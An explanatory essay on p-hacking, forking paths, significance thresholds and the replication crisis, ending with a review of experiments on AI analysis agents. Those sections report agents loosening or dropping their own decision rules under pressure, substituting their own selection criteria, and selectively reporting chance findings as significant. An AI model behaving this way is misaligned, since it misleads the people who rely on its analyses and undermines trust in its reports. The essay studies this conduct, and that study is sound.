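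Chugg and colleagues stress that the guarantee concerns expected losses and no longer the probability of an error. In the example with cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.07, the agent reports a false effect 7% of the time, so a reader who takes every claim as a 5% claim will still be misled. The agent must also choose the e-value before it sees the data. Computing four e-values and reporting the largest is the same kind of search as rerunning a test until it is significant, though there are valid ways to combine e-values, such as multiplying them across independent tests. Grünwald notes that systematic work on e-values began only in 2019, so many problems that have a standard p-value still have no e-value.

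### Should there be a fixed threshold at all?

An agent that moves the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 is loosening a standard that statisticians have disputed for years. In *Redefine statistical significance* (2017), Benjamin, Berger and colleagues proposed lowering the default threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They consider the current standard of evidence too low in many fields and a leading cause of findings that do not replicate. Six of the proposal's 72 authors explained on The Brains Blog that results between 0.005 and 0.05 would count as "suggestive". In *Questions and Answers* (2017), Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues say the stricter threshold would apply only to relationships that multiple studies have not yet demonstrated.

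In the example of 1,000 effects, lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduces false positives from 45 to between 4 and 5, and about 92% of significant findings are true. But power falls from 80% to 50%, and restoring it would take about 70% more participants.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that no single number suits every study, and that researchers should report and justify all their design choices, including the significance level. *Redefine or Justify?*, a later commentary, adds that under their proposal researchers would set the level before collecting data and stop using the phrase "statistically significant". On this view, a lenient level can be proper. The city might decide that missing a useful scheme is worse than funding a useless one, and announce a 10% level before the lottery. Its test would then have about 88% power to detect an effect of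 6.2 points, up from 80%, and everyone would know that the false-positive rate was 10%. A p-value of 0.08 from the planned analysis would count as significant. The same p-value would mean less if the agent chose the 10% level afterwards, because nobody would know how far it would have loosened the threshold.

Other statisticians would abandon cut-offs. Hemerik and Koning summarise their argument that a threshold draws attention away from the size of the effect and other relevant evidence, and treats p-values on either side of it as different in kind. Koning adds that a fixed threshold gives researchers a reason to p-hack and to leave weak results unpublished. An agent that reported only an estimate, an interval and an exact p-value would have no threshold to loosen. The objection is that somebody still has to decide whether to fund the scheme, and without a significance level there is no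 guarantee about how often such decisions are wrong. Hemerik and Koning also point out that confidence intervals need a level too.

They themselves worry that if some journals require 0.005 during the transition while others accept 0.05, researchers can look at the p-value and then pick the journal. Today's single convention, whatever its faults, keeps the significance level independent of the data because everyone uses the same one. An analysis agent told only to "use an appropriate significance level" has no fixed level and could choose one after seeing the p-value. The positions differ on which level to use, or whether to have one, but none of them supports picking a level to fit the result.

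### What agents do with their own decision rules

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether agents bend their estimates, their standards or both. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same survey data. Each agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, carry it out, and give a verdict of "support", "lack of support" or "not testable". The researchers told the agents not to tune their results, but did not ask for a rule linking estimates to the verdict.

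Each agent did 20 independent runs under each of three prompts. The default prompt was neutral. A biased prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. A confirmatory prompt told it to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". (The methods section describes this last condition differently, as an instruction to audit an earlier null result, so the exact wording behind the findings is a little uncertain.)

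| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, default | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significant in the predicted direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs with a verdict of "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates moved by about 7 percentage points, a shift that chance could explain, but the share of its verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%. Codex changed little on either measure. The biased prompt had a small effect on both agents' verdicts, raising the number of supportive runs from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

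The confirmatory prompt may have affected Codex's estimates slightly more than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. Under that prompt, the share of Codex's estimates that were significant in the opposite direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices of specification. But a search for supporting results would produce such a drop, though the difference could be due to chance.

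Claude Code reached the opposite verdict from nearly the same estimates. It plainly stretched a significance threshold in only one of its 20 confirmatory runs, where it treated p = 0.10 as support and described the result as "the largest negative point estimate". It softened its standard in different ways in two other runs. In one, it declared support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the predicted direction, a rule it adopted after the fact. If the 18 estimates were independent, at least 16 would point that way by chance about once in 1,500 times. But they came from the same survey, so chance variation in that one sample can push most of them the same way. In the other run, it relied on a looser count instead of the primary test in its own plan, which was not significant.

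Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code mostly left out decision rules rather than loosening them. Under the default prompt, 11 of its 20 plans (12 by another count in the paper) stated an explicit rule, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, 8 of 20 did. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, compared with 2 of 9 under the default prompt.

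But missing rules cannot fully explain the change, because the number of plans without a rule rose by only three while the number of supportive verdicts rose by 16. The same counts imply that none of the 11 default runs with a rule reached support, whereas at least 6 of the 8 confirmatory runs with a rule did. Some of those eight rules may have been easier to satisfy, since the number of plans with demanding rules, such as four out of six, fell from six to two. The agent may have ignored others, as only two confirmatory conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 of the 20 default ones. A written rule gave little protection when the instruction favored support and nothing forced the agent to apply the rule.

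No confirmatory Codex run moved its significance threshold to 0.10, but five used either-or rules, compared with one default run. These rules declare support if the result is significant for either the number of immigrants in a country or the rate of new arrivals. An either-or rule can nearly double the chance of a false positive, even though each individual test stays at 5%. Three of Codex's confirmatory plans also had a formal rule section, while none of its default plans did.

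The experiment measures how far verdicts can diverge from estimates, but not how many verdicts were false, because the true effect of immigration on these attitudes is unknown. It also covers only one question and two agents, which behaved quite differently.

Agents can depart from a stated standard even when nobody asks for a particular finding. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 97 long biological analyses, divided into 662 subtasks. Many subtasks had precise instructions, such as finding genes with a log fold change of at least 0.25 and a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value below 0.05. The researchers examined failed answers to 150 of the subtasks and grouped those with similar errors, which made up 42% of the failures. In 22% to 34% of the grouped failures, depending on the model and the software that ran it, agents had replaced the stated selection criterion with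 their own. (These figures exclude Grok 4.3, which often wrote answers from memory.) In a separate group of failures, agents used uncorrected p-values or an overly permissive test and reported several times too many significant genes.

Every answer in the analysis was the agent's first and only try at the subtask, with no feedback, so the result does not by itself show that agents loosen thresholds after a failure. Some agents instead made the criteria stricter, adding cut-offs to the one they had been given and losing genes that belonged on the list. *OmicsBench* also has a mode in which an agent learns that its answer fell short and may try again, up to three attempts in all. Scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13 out of 1 in that mode. Shaked and Nagisetty warn that an agent could get part of such a gain by loosening a threshold until its gene list passes, but they did not measure how often that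 happened.

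## What did scientists learn from p-hacking and forking paths?

Researchers were searching their data for significant results long before AI agents existed, and statisticians have written about the problem since at least the 1960s. Early critics worried about how many tests an analyst ran, and later critics also asked what the analyst would have done if the data had come out differently.

### From data-dredging to the replication crisis

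In 1966 Hanan Selvin and Alan Stuart classified the ways in which survey researchers dredge their data. *Snooping* means running a list of tests fixed in advance. *Fishing* means using the data to choose which variables from a fixed list stay in the model. *Hunting* means searching the data for anything of interest, as an agent does when it receives a folder of data and an open question. They thought the existing procedures for snooping were of little use in surveys, because survey researchers can rarely state precise hypotheses before they see the data.

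The economist Edward Leamer published a book on "specification searches" in 1978. In a more combative lecture, *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described economists who fit many models at a computer terminal, perhaps thousands, and report the one or few they like. He accepted that they often mean well, but argued that the search invalidates the standard theory of inference.

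Leamer's main example used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression with every available variable implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then asked how far this estimate could move if analysts disagreed about which variables were essential. For an analyst who treated only the punishment variables as essential, the estimate could fall anywhere between 0.9 and 22.6 murders prevented. For one who treated only the economic variables as essential, it could range from 25.6 murders prevented to 12.4 additional murders. Leamer called such a result fragile and wanted researchers to report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions. He also advised them to ask themselves, before looking at the data, what they would do if their favourite estimate had the wrong sign.

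The problem drew much wider attention in the 2010s during the replication crisis, when researchers repeated published studies and often failed to find the same effects. In a prominent 2011 paper, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence of extrasensory perception. In one experiment, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01). Independent attempts to repeat Bem's experiments failed. Also in 2011, Simmons and colleagues published their simulations of how a few ordinary choices multiply false positives.

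### How common was p-hacking?

In a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to measure how many psychologists made such choices. They invited 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 2,155 responded. To encourage honesty, they told some respondents that a charity would receive more money if a scoring system rated their answers as truthful. The table shows some of that group's results.

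| Practice | Share who admitted doing it at least once |
|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's outcome measures out of the paper | 66.5% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 58.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how this changes the result | 43.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as one predicted from the start | 35.0% |
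| Rounding a p-value down, such as reporting 0.054 as below 0.05 | 23.3% |
| Falsifying data | 1.7% |

Respondents who admitted to a practice usually thought they had been justified. When John and colleagues later asked psychologists about the same practices in general, the psychologists typically said the practices were hard to defend.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that several of the survey's questions were ambiguous. For example, a careful researcher who runs many extra checks cannot publish them all, and so would have to admit to leaving out measures. Their larger objection was that the survey counted people who had ever done something. That count is poor evidence of how often they do it, just as the fact that nearly everyone has told a lie does not show that most statements are lies.

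Researchers reworded questions from an earlier survey about such practices and put them to 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association, also asking in what share of their published findings they had used each practice. Of the respondents, 47% said they had at some point claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected only about 10% of findings. Similarly, 22% had rounded down p-values, which affected 3.9% of findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who had ever used a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected.

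The second survey gives a better idea of how much of the literature each practice affects. Its lower figures are still a concern, because they apply to each practice separately and a paper needs only one to produce a false positive. Both surveys relied on researchers' candour and could count only the choices they remembered making.

### Why a single test can be one of many

In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Gelman and Loken argued that a researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple-comparisons problem if different data would have led to a different test. They distinguished this from choosing a test in advance and from running several tests and reporting the best. They thought many researchers were choosing their single test based on the data while defending themselves against the charge of running several and reporting the best.

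Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they were testing one specific hypothesis, based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this, but pointed out that the hypothesis left much of the analysis open. The study combined red and pink, but a difference in only one of the colours would also have fitted the theory. It counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another study published in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Researchers could also have explained a pattern that appeared among college students but not older women, or the reverse. Someone looking at a single dataset could see each choice as the only sensible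 one.

Forking paths are easy to confuse with multiple testing, in which a researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, published a question from an economics student who thought the two were the same.

Suppose an analyst studying the job-training lottery plots the employment gap separately for men and women, sees that it is larger among women, and tests only the women. If the groups are the same size and have similar employment rates, the larger gap will also have the smaller p-value. She will therefore report a false positive in the same cases as an analyst who tests both groups and keeps the better result. This happens 9.75% of the time, but anyone who counts her tests will find only one and expect a rate of 5%.

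Not every choice that depends on the data does this. Suppose a second analyst tests whichever sex has fewer missing phone numbers in records made before the lottery. Different records would have led her to a different test, but her false-positive rate is still 5%, because the missing numbers have nothing to do with who was lucky in the lottery. In general,

false-positive rate = sum over all analyses q of Pr(analyst selects q) × Pr(p ≤ α in q | analyst selects q),

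counting only analyses that the analyst would report as evidence of an effect. If the reason for choosing q is unrelated to its p-value, the second probability stays at 5% for every q, and so does the total. In the first analyst's case it is 9.75% for both sexes.

Forking paths raise the false-positive rate only if the analyst's choice depends on something that is correlated with the estimated effect, and more than one path can lead to a claim of an effect. An analyst who tests the women if the effect among them looks large, and otherwise reports no effect, has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, because she would never have claimed an effect among men.

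Rubin (2017), in *the garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a psychological scale if its answers agree poorly with the rest of the scale in the sample. This creates a fork, because the researcher might have kept the question with a different sample. By the reasoning above, this fork does little harm if the agreement between questions is unrelated to the estimated effect.

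Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for tests they never ran. A p-value is itself a statement about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how they would have analysed other data. Gelman and Loken doubt researchers who insist that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data, partly because those researchers could have registered their plan in advance. They have more sympathy for researchers who say that different data would rightly have led to a different paper, since a paper should report what the researchers found. But those researchers can no longer say that a result this extreme would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

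Gelman and Loken show that other analyses were available to Beall and Tracy, but not that Beall and Tracy would have used them. Their argument means that a 5% error rate is no longer guaranteed, but it does not provide an estimate of the true rate. They do not claim that the findings they criticise must be false, and they expect less trouble where effects and samples are large and measurements are precise.

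### When honest analysts disagree

Nobody can observe how a researcher would have analysed the data had they turned out differently, so several projects gave the same data to many researchers. In *Many analysts, one dataset*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences in results.

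In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a similar project with brain scans from 108 people. Seventy teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significant. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images in the same way, and that they disagreed widely on most of the questions. But *Go Figure*, a paper about how neuroscientists display their images, points out that the disagreement shrank when the researchers compared the teams' statistical maps without a significance threshold. Many of those maps were strongly correlated, so much of the disagreement came from turning similar evidence into a yes or a no.

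*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), by Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, had the most teams of these three projects, with 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams worked on the question about immigration and social policy that Alizadeh and colleagues later gave to coding agents. The organisers promised co-authorship to every team that finished, whatever it found, and required teams to have an analysis plan before running their models. The 71 teams with numerical results produced 1,253 models.

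A little over half of the estimates were not significant. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which gave 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, along with characteristics of the teams such as their expertise and beliefs. Their models using this information left 95.2% of the variation in estimates unexplained.

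Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, found this less alarming. The data contained six measures of support for social policy and at least two of immigration, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Much of the variation was between models from the same team, and most estimates were close to zero, in line with the earlier study that the teams began by reproducing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to replicate a finding or identify the best test.

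Engzell's criticism weakens the claim that the teams disagreed about a single quantity. But a vague question also makes p-hacking easier, because it gives a lone analyst more results to choose from.

None of these projects measured p-hacking. If each team chooses a valid analysis without regard to its result, each has a 5% false-positive rate, however much the teams differ. The differences mean that a single team's confidence interval understates the uncertainty. A p-hacker would report only one end of that spread of results. If one analyst had run all 29 analyses of the red-card data and published only the largest estimate, readers would have been told that dark-skinned players face nearly three times the odds of a red card, while the median team found odds 31% higher.

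### Reporting every reasonable analysis

For researchers who cannot recruit dozens of teams, Silberzahn and colleagues recommended a multiverse analysis or a specification curve, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. In a *multiverse analysis*, a researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. A *specification curve* plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. Both develop Leamer's idea of reporting how the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

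For the job-training data, the list might contain two dates, analyses with and without control variables, and three samples (everyone, people under 30, and people aged 30 or over). That makes 12 specifications. City officials who saw all 12 would know that the 8-point effect came from one sample and one date.

The city could also test all 12 specifications together. It would use a computer to shuffle the training places among the 2,000 people thousands of times, running all 12 specifications after each shuffle. If 20% of the shuffles gave at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower, the agent's 0.03 would be unremarkable. Counting the significant specifications is a poor substitute, because all 12 rely on the same lottery, and one chance difference between the groups can make many of them significant.

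The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which analyses it includes. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that the method assumes every included analysis is correct, so a few bad ones can hide a real effect or create a false one. The person choosing the analyses can also pick them with the results in mind.

A list of analysis choices may also miss some that matter. Breznau and colleagues simulated a multiverse of 2,304 models, in which 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation in estimates. For the real teams, the recorded decisions and team characteristics explained less than 5%. The teams had made many small choices that nobody thought to list.

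### What reaches print

Journals are also more likely to publish studies with significant results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract information from 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 political science journals. Among articles that used statistical methods, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, while more than 90% highlighted at least one significant result.

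The strength of this filter depends on how often studies produce null results. If each article reported one test, and half of all tests came out null, a ratio of 90 significant results to 2 null results in print would mean that significant results were 45 times as likely to appear. Briggs and colleagues put the figure at between about 10 and 100, under a range of assumptions about statistical power and the share of tested effects that are real.

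Preregistered studies and experiments reported somewhat more null results, but the difference was small compared with the overall selection against null results. *Registered reports*, a stricter format in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before the results exist, seem to have a larger effect. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard articles had significant results, versus 44% of registered reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

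Researchers disagree about how much of the distortion comes from p-hacking and how much from selective publication. P-hacking changes the results a study reports, while selective publication hides some studies and can leave the results of the published ones unaltered. Briggs and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two. Studies with access to unpublished work suggest that much of the selection happens before an editor is involved. In 2014, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits examined a programme of survey experiments and found that null results often went unpublished because researchers never wrote them up. In 2023, Brodeur and colleagues examined confidential journal submissions and found that test results already clustered around the significance threshold, in a pattern that suggested p-hacking. Peer review changed this pattern little. Authors may still have been anticipating what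 editors want.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reanalysed 110 published articles. When other researchers made different but reasonable choices with the same data, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. The share was only 45% when the reanalysis changed how the outcome was measured, although few reanalyses made that change. Published results became sharply more frequent just past the significance threshold, but the reanalysis results did not.

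The missing jump is good evidence of selection, but it doesn't show whether authors or journals did the selecting. A different specification will tend to give a weaker result whether an author picked the luckiest of several specifications or ran only one and a journal accepted the paper because that one was lucky. The 72% figure also depends on the reanalysts, who chose their own checks, and more experienced teams found fewer robust results. Still, the median effect in the reanalyses was 99% as large as the original, so most of these findings were far from pure artefacts of selection.

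### How an agent differs from a human analyst

P-hacking and selective publication are harder to tell apart when an agent does the work, because in one session it can run what would once have been twenty separate studies and report only one. Time and effort also limit an agent's search less than a human's. The most prolific team in Breznau and colleagues' project submitted 124 models, and an agent can write a loop that runs that many in minutes.

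However, an agent's work is easier to inspect than a human researcher's. Surveys of psychologists relied on the respondents' memory and honesty, whereas the harness around an agent can save every script and result. Anyone who reads the saved log can see whether the agent ran twenty tests and reported one, but not what choices it would have made with other data.

Gelman and Loken could only infer from similar studies how researchers would have analyzed different data, since no researcher can forget a dataset and start again. An AI agent can start again from the same files and instructions with no memory of the first attempt, so researchers can change only the data and observe what the agent does. They would need access to the same version of the model and many runs, because an agent may make different choices even when nothing has changed.

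## How often do AI agents report effects that do not exist?

Researchers can measure an agent's false-positive rate by repeatedly giving it data with no real effect and counting how often it reports a significant one. Two studies from November 2026 did this and found very different rates. Agents reported a false effect about 11% of the time when they could change only one part of the analysis, and between 54% and 98% of the time when they could choose what to test and on whom.

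### Searching with one outcome and one test

He and colleagues built their experiments from real databases. In one, they took users of a beer-review website, counted the ratings each user gave over the next 90 days, and randomly assigned each user to a "treatment" that did nothing. The other three databases covered advertisement click rates, racing drivers' finishing positions and the value of purchases of Amazon products. Eleven language models, including several versions of Google's Gemma 4, each analysed 240 such experiments, with 60 random assignments for each of the four datasets.

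He and colleagues told the model that a product team believed in the treatment and wanted to know whether its effect was significant at the 5% level. They fixed the outcome, the sample and the test, so the model could change only the *covariate adjustment*, which corrects for differences that existed before the experiment began. For example, if chance puts more of the keen reviewers in the treatment group, adjusting for past ratings removes much of the resulting gap between the groups.

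In each of ten rounds, the model wrote a small program that computed such measures from old records, then saw its estimate, confidence interval and p-value. In the last round, the model chose which analysis to report, and it could choose one from any earlier round.

The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of the experiments. The rate for individual models ranged from 9.6% to 12.5%, but with 240 experiments each, chance could easily produce a spread that wide. The study therefore provides no evidence that some of these models search more than others.

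The models' first analyses, written before they had seen any results, were significant 7.5% of the time, above the 5% expected of an analysis chosen in advance. Although He and colleagues do not explain the excess, two details of their set-up suggest that it is mostly due to chance.

All the models seem to have analysed the same 240 random assignments. If so, an unlucky set of assignments would have raised the rate for every model at once, and eleven models would provide little more information than one. A rate of 7.5% is 18 false positives in 240 experiments, where 12 would be expected. A sound test would produce at least 18 about 6% of the time.

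He and colleagues also ran a larger check with 2,000 fresh random assignments across ten datasets, fixing the analysis of each batch of data before revealing its outcomes. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.9% of the time with one model's programs and 95.0% with another's, so the test itself appears sound. It could still be slightly off in the smallest dataset, which had only 450 racing records.

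Searching raised the models' false-positive rate by about half, from 7.5% in their first analyses to 11.1%. He and colleagues say that searching doubles the rate, which is true relative to the nominal 5%. When a rule made the models commit to an analysis before each new batch of outcomes arrived, the rate was 6.8%.

### Searching for one compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents much more freedom. They simulated 100 trials of their 2,000-person employment programme, each spread over four sites. The data recorded nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt, psychological distress and self-rated health, at six and twelve months. The programme affected none of these 18 measurements. The data also included each person's age, sex, education, household and work history, any of which could define a subgroup.

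The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", meaning the next study by the team running the evaluation. It invited the agent to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants. The agent was also told to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so it was not being asked to deceive anyone. It had to use the ordinary regression and two-sided test specified in a codebook, but could choose the outcome, date, participants and control variables.

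Gunsilius and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-6-Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5). The table shows how often the main finding was significant at the 5% level, excluding a few runs that ended in errors or refusals.

| Model | Reports with a significant main finding | Median number of tests in those reports, by the agent's own count |
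|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 |

The agents that counted the most tests had the lowest false-positive rates, although running more tests normally raises the chance of a false positive. GPT-6-Luna found a significant result in 97 of its 99 datasets, so nearly every dataset contained one for an agent to find. The other models probably found significant results about as often but sometimes chose not to present one as their main finding. The differences between the models' rates therefore reflect what they chose to report more than how widely they searched.

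Agents don't always claim that the effect in a significant main finding is real. More than half of the Claude models' significant findings came with an opening statement that the result failed a correction or was consistent with chance. If findings with such a statement don't count as false positives, the rate falls to about 26% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for GPT-6.1-Sol, and hardly changes for GPT-6-Luna. Even the Claude models still presented a false effect without withdrawing it about five times as often as a 5% test should.

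Simulated data can be tidier than real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from three published economics studies. These covered a wellness programme for employees, an information video for mothers working in schools, and a survey of consumers. In the wellness and video studies, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment. In the consumer survey, they added an imaginary treatment and assigned it at random. The outcomes kept the irregularities of real data, but any link with the treatment was due to chance.

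The researchers ran only GPT-6-Luna on these data, with 34 reshuffled datasets per study. It reported a significant effect in all 34 wellness datasets, 33 of the video datasets and 32 of the consumer datasets, or 97.1% overall. The agent is unlikely to have been repeating published results from memory, because the researchers had renamed the variables, changed the years and removed identifying names, and a search of the logs from 24,542 sessions found no mention of the studies' authors or titles.

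The false positives came from selective reporting, not from faulty tests. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's finished analyses unchanged on new null data, the results were significant only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Even if each analysis would be wrong only 5% of the time on new data, 98% of the reports can be wrong, because the agent reports an analysis only when its result happens to be significant.

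### Why the rates differ so much

The two studies differ in what the agent could change, what it had to deliver and how many analyses it ran.

| | He and colleagues | Gunsilius and colleagues (simulated data) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could change | Covariate adjustment | Outcome, date, participants, control variables |
| What the agent had to deliver | A verdict on one effect | One compelling finding |
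| Number of analyses | 10 | Typically 90 to 378, by the agents' own count |
| False positives without selection | 7.5% (first analysis) | 4.1% to 5.9% (GPT-6-Luna's analyses on new data) |
| False positives with selection | 9.6% to 12.5% | 54% to 98% |

The number of analyses matters less than how much they differ. In He and colleagues' experiments, every analysis compared the same units on the same outcome under the same random assignment. An adjustment removes only the part of a chance difference between the groups that past records can predict, so two good adjustments will leave nearly the same difference.

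The widths of the confidence intervals roughly indicate how similar the estimates were. If one well-fitted adjustment includes everything in another, the correlation between their estimates roughly equals the narrower interval's width divided by the wider one's. In He and colleagues' main experiments, a model's first program reduced the interval to an average of 88.8% of its unadjusted width. Their best search method, which kept adding useful programs for ten rounds, reduced it to 84.6%. Dividing 84.6 by 88.8 gives a correlation of about 0.95 between the estimates at the start and end of the search, so the agents' ten attempts were close to repeats of a single attempt.

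An agent analysing the employment programme could run tests whose results were far less correlated. Debt and self-rated health are only loosely related, so a chance result in one is little help in predicting a chance result in the other. Men and women are separate groups, so a test on men is independent of the same test on women. If the 18 measurements were unrelated, testing each once on all participants would give at least one false positive 60% of the time. Testing each separately for men and women would raise that to 84%, and the agent could still split the data by age, site, education or parenthood.

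It helps to ask how many independent tests would give the same false-positive rates. To get from 7.5% to 11.1%, He and colleagues' agents needed the equivalent of about one and a half independent tests, each with the 7.5% rate of the first analysis. To reach 98% with ordinary 5% tests, GPT-6-Luna needed the equivalent of about 76. (This number is imprecise, since it depends on just two datasets in which the agent reported nothing significant.)

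The requests also differed. He and colleagues' agents could complete their task by reporting that the effect was not significant, whereas an agent that has to supply a compelling finding can hardly use a null result. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a non-significant result in nearly half of its reports.

A different request would probably not have raised He and colleagues' false-positive rates much. They took programs that the models had written under the rule about committing in advance, ran them all on the complete data, and picked the most significant result each time. This gave false-positive rates of 8.8% to 12.1%, about the same as the agents reached by themselves, so the agents were already getting about as many false positives as ten adjustments could produce. In the employment data, by contrast, the available analyses could produce a false positive almost every time, so the rate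 depended on which result each model led with.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and data, and neither varied the agent's choice of analyses and the wording of the request separately on data with no real effect. An experiment on such data that gave the same agent both requests, each with a narrow and a wide choice of analyses, would show how much each factor contributes to false positives.

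Rewolinski and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex one fixed yes-or-no question per dataset but let it choose the statistical model. It answered each question 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. Some runs also included a distraction, such as irrelevant columns or an opening remark that the answer was surely "yes".

The agent's answers were scores from 0 to 100, so the experiment does not give a comparable false-positive rate. But in five of the 11 datasets, the agent mostly answered "yes" on the real data and gave clearly different scores on the shuffled data. In a sixth, about Californian schools, it leaned towards "yes" on the real data (an average of 55.8), but these scores overlapped more with its scores on the shuffled data. An agent with a specific question can often tell real data from shuffled data, but not reliably.

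### Choosing the wrong test

Kucharski gave Claude Code random data on 100 imaginary people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns (*The era of the statisticAIn?*, a newsletter post). The agent reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When Kucharski pointed out that it had made many comparisons, the agent corrected for about 25 tests, got a p-value of 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

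A new session with the same data then reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. Testing every pair of variables does not easily explain a value that small. The dataset's 11 variables make 55 pairs, and valid tests of all 55 would produce a p-value of 0.0001 or less in under 1% of random datasets. The agent may have been unlucky or run more than 55 tests, but it may also have used an unsuitable test.

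An unsuitable test is unreliable even if the agent runs it only once. If a test treats pupils in the same class as unrelated, and so makes the standard error half as large as it should be, it will give a false positive about 33% of the time. This happens on new data as well as old, so the fault is easy to distinguish in a simulation from the effect of selecting significant results.

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. They built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives the agent a question and a dataset, and the agent must choose a test, compute the p-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The researchers compare its answer with a reference analysis checked by experts.

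GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached the right conclusion on 92.9% of attempts at the 203 easy tasks and 58.3% of attempts at the 222 hard ones, which need more specialised methods or contain deliberately damaged data. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. In one example, the task was to determine whether tumours with more mutations also have a higher proportion of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but ran a linear regression anyway, and those values made the result highly significant. A test based on ranks, which extreme values barely affect, showed no significant relationship.

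GPT-5.4 was wrong about a quarter of the time across all 425 tasks. This error rate includes real effects that the agent missed and answers that the scoring program could not read, so it is not a false-positive rate. Targeted training seems to help. Fisher-R1, a much smaller model that Miao and colleagues trained on simulated problems with known answers, was right on 65.8% of attempts at the hard tasks.

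Newer agents may also make fewer such mistakes, at least on familiar kinds of problem. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna reanalyse data from a well-known minimum-wage study thousands of times. A stronger model reviewed the analyses and judged 98.5% of them free of major errors.

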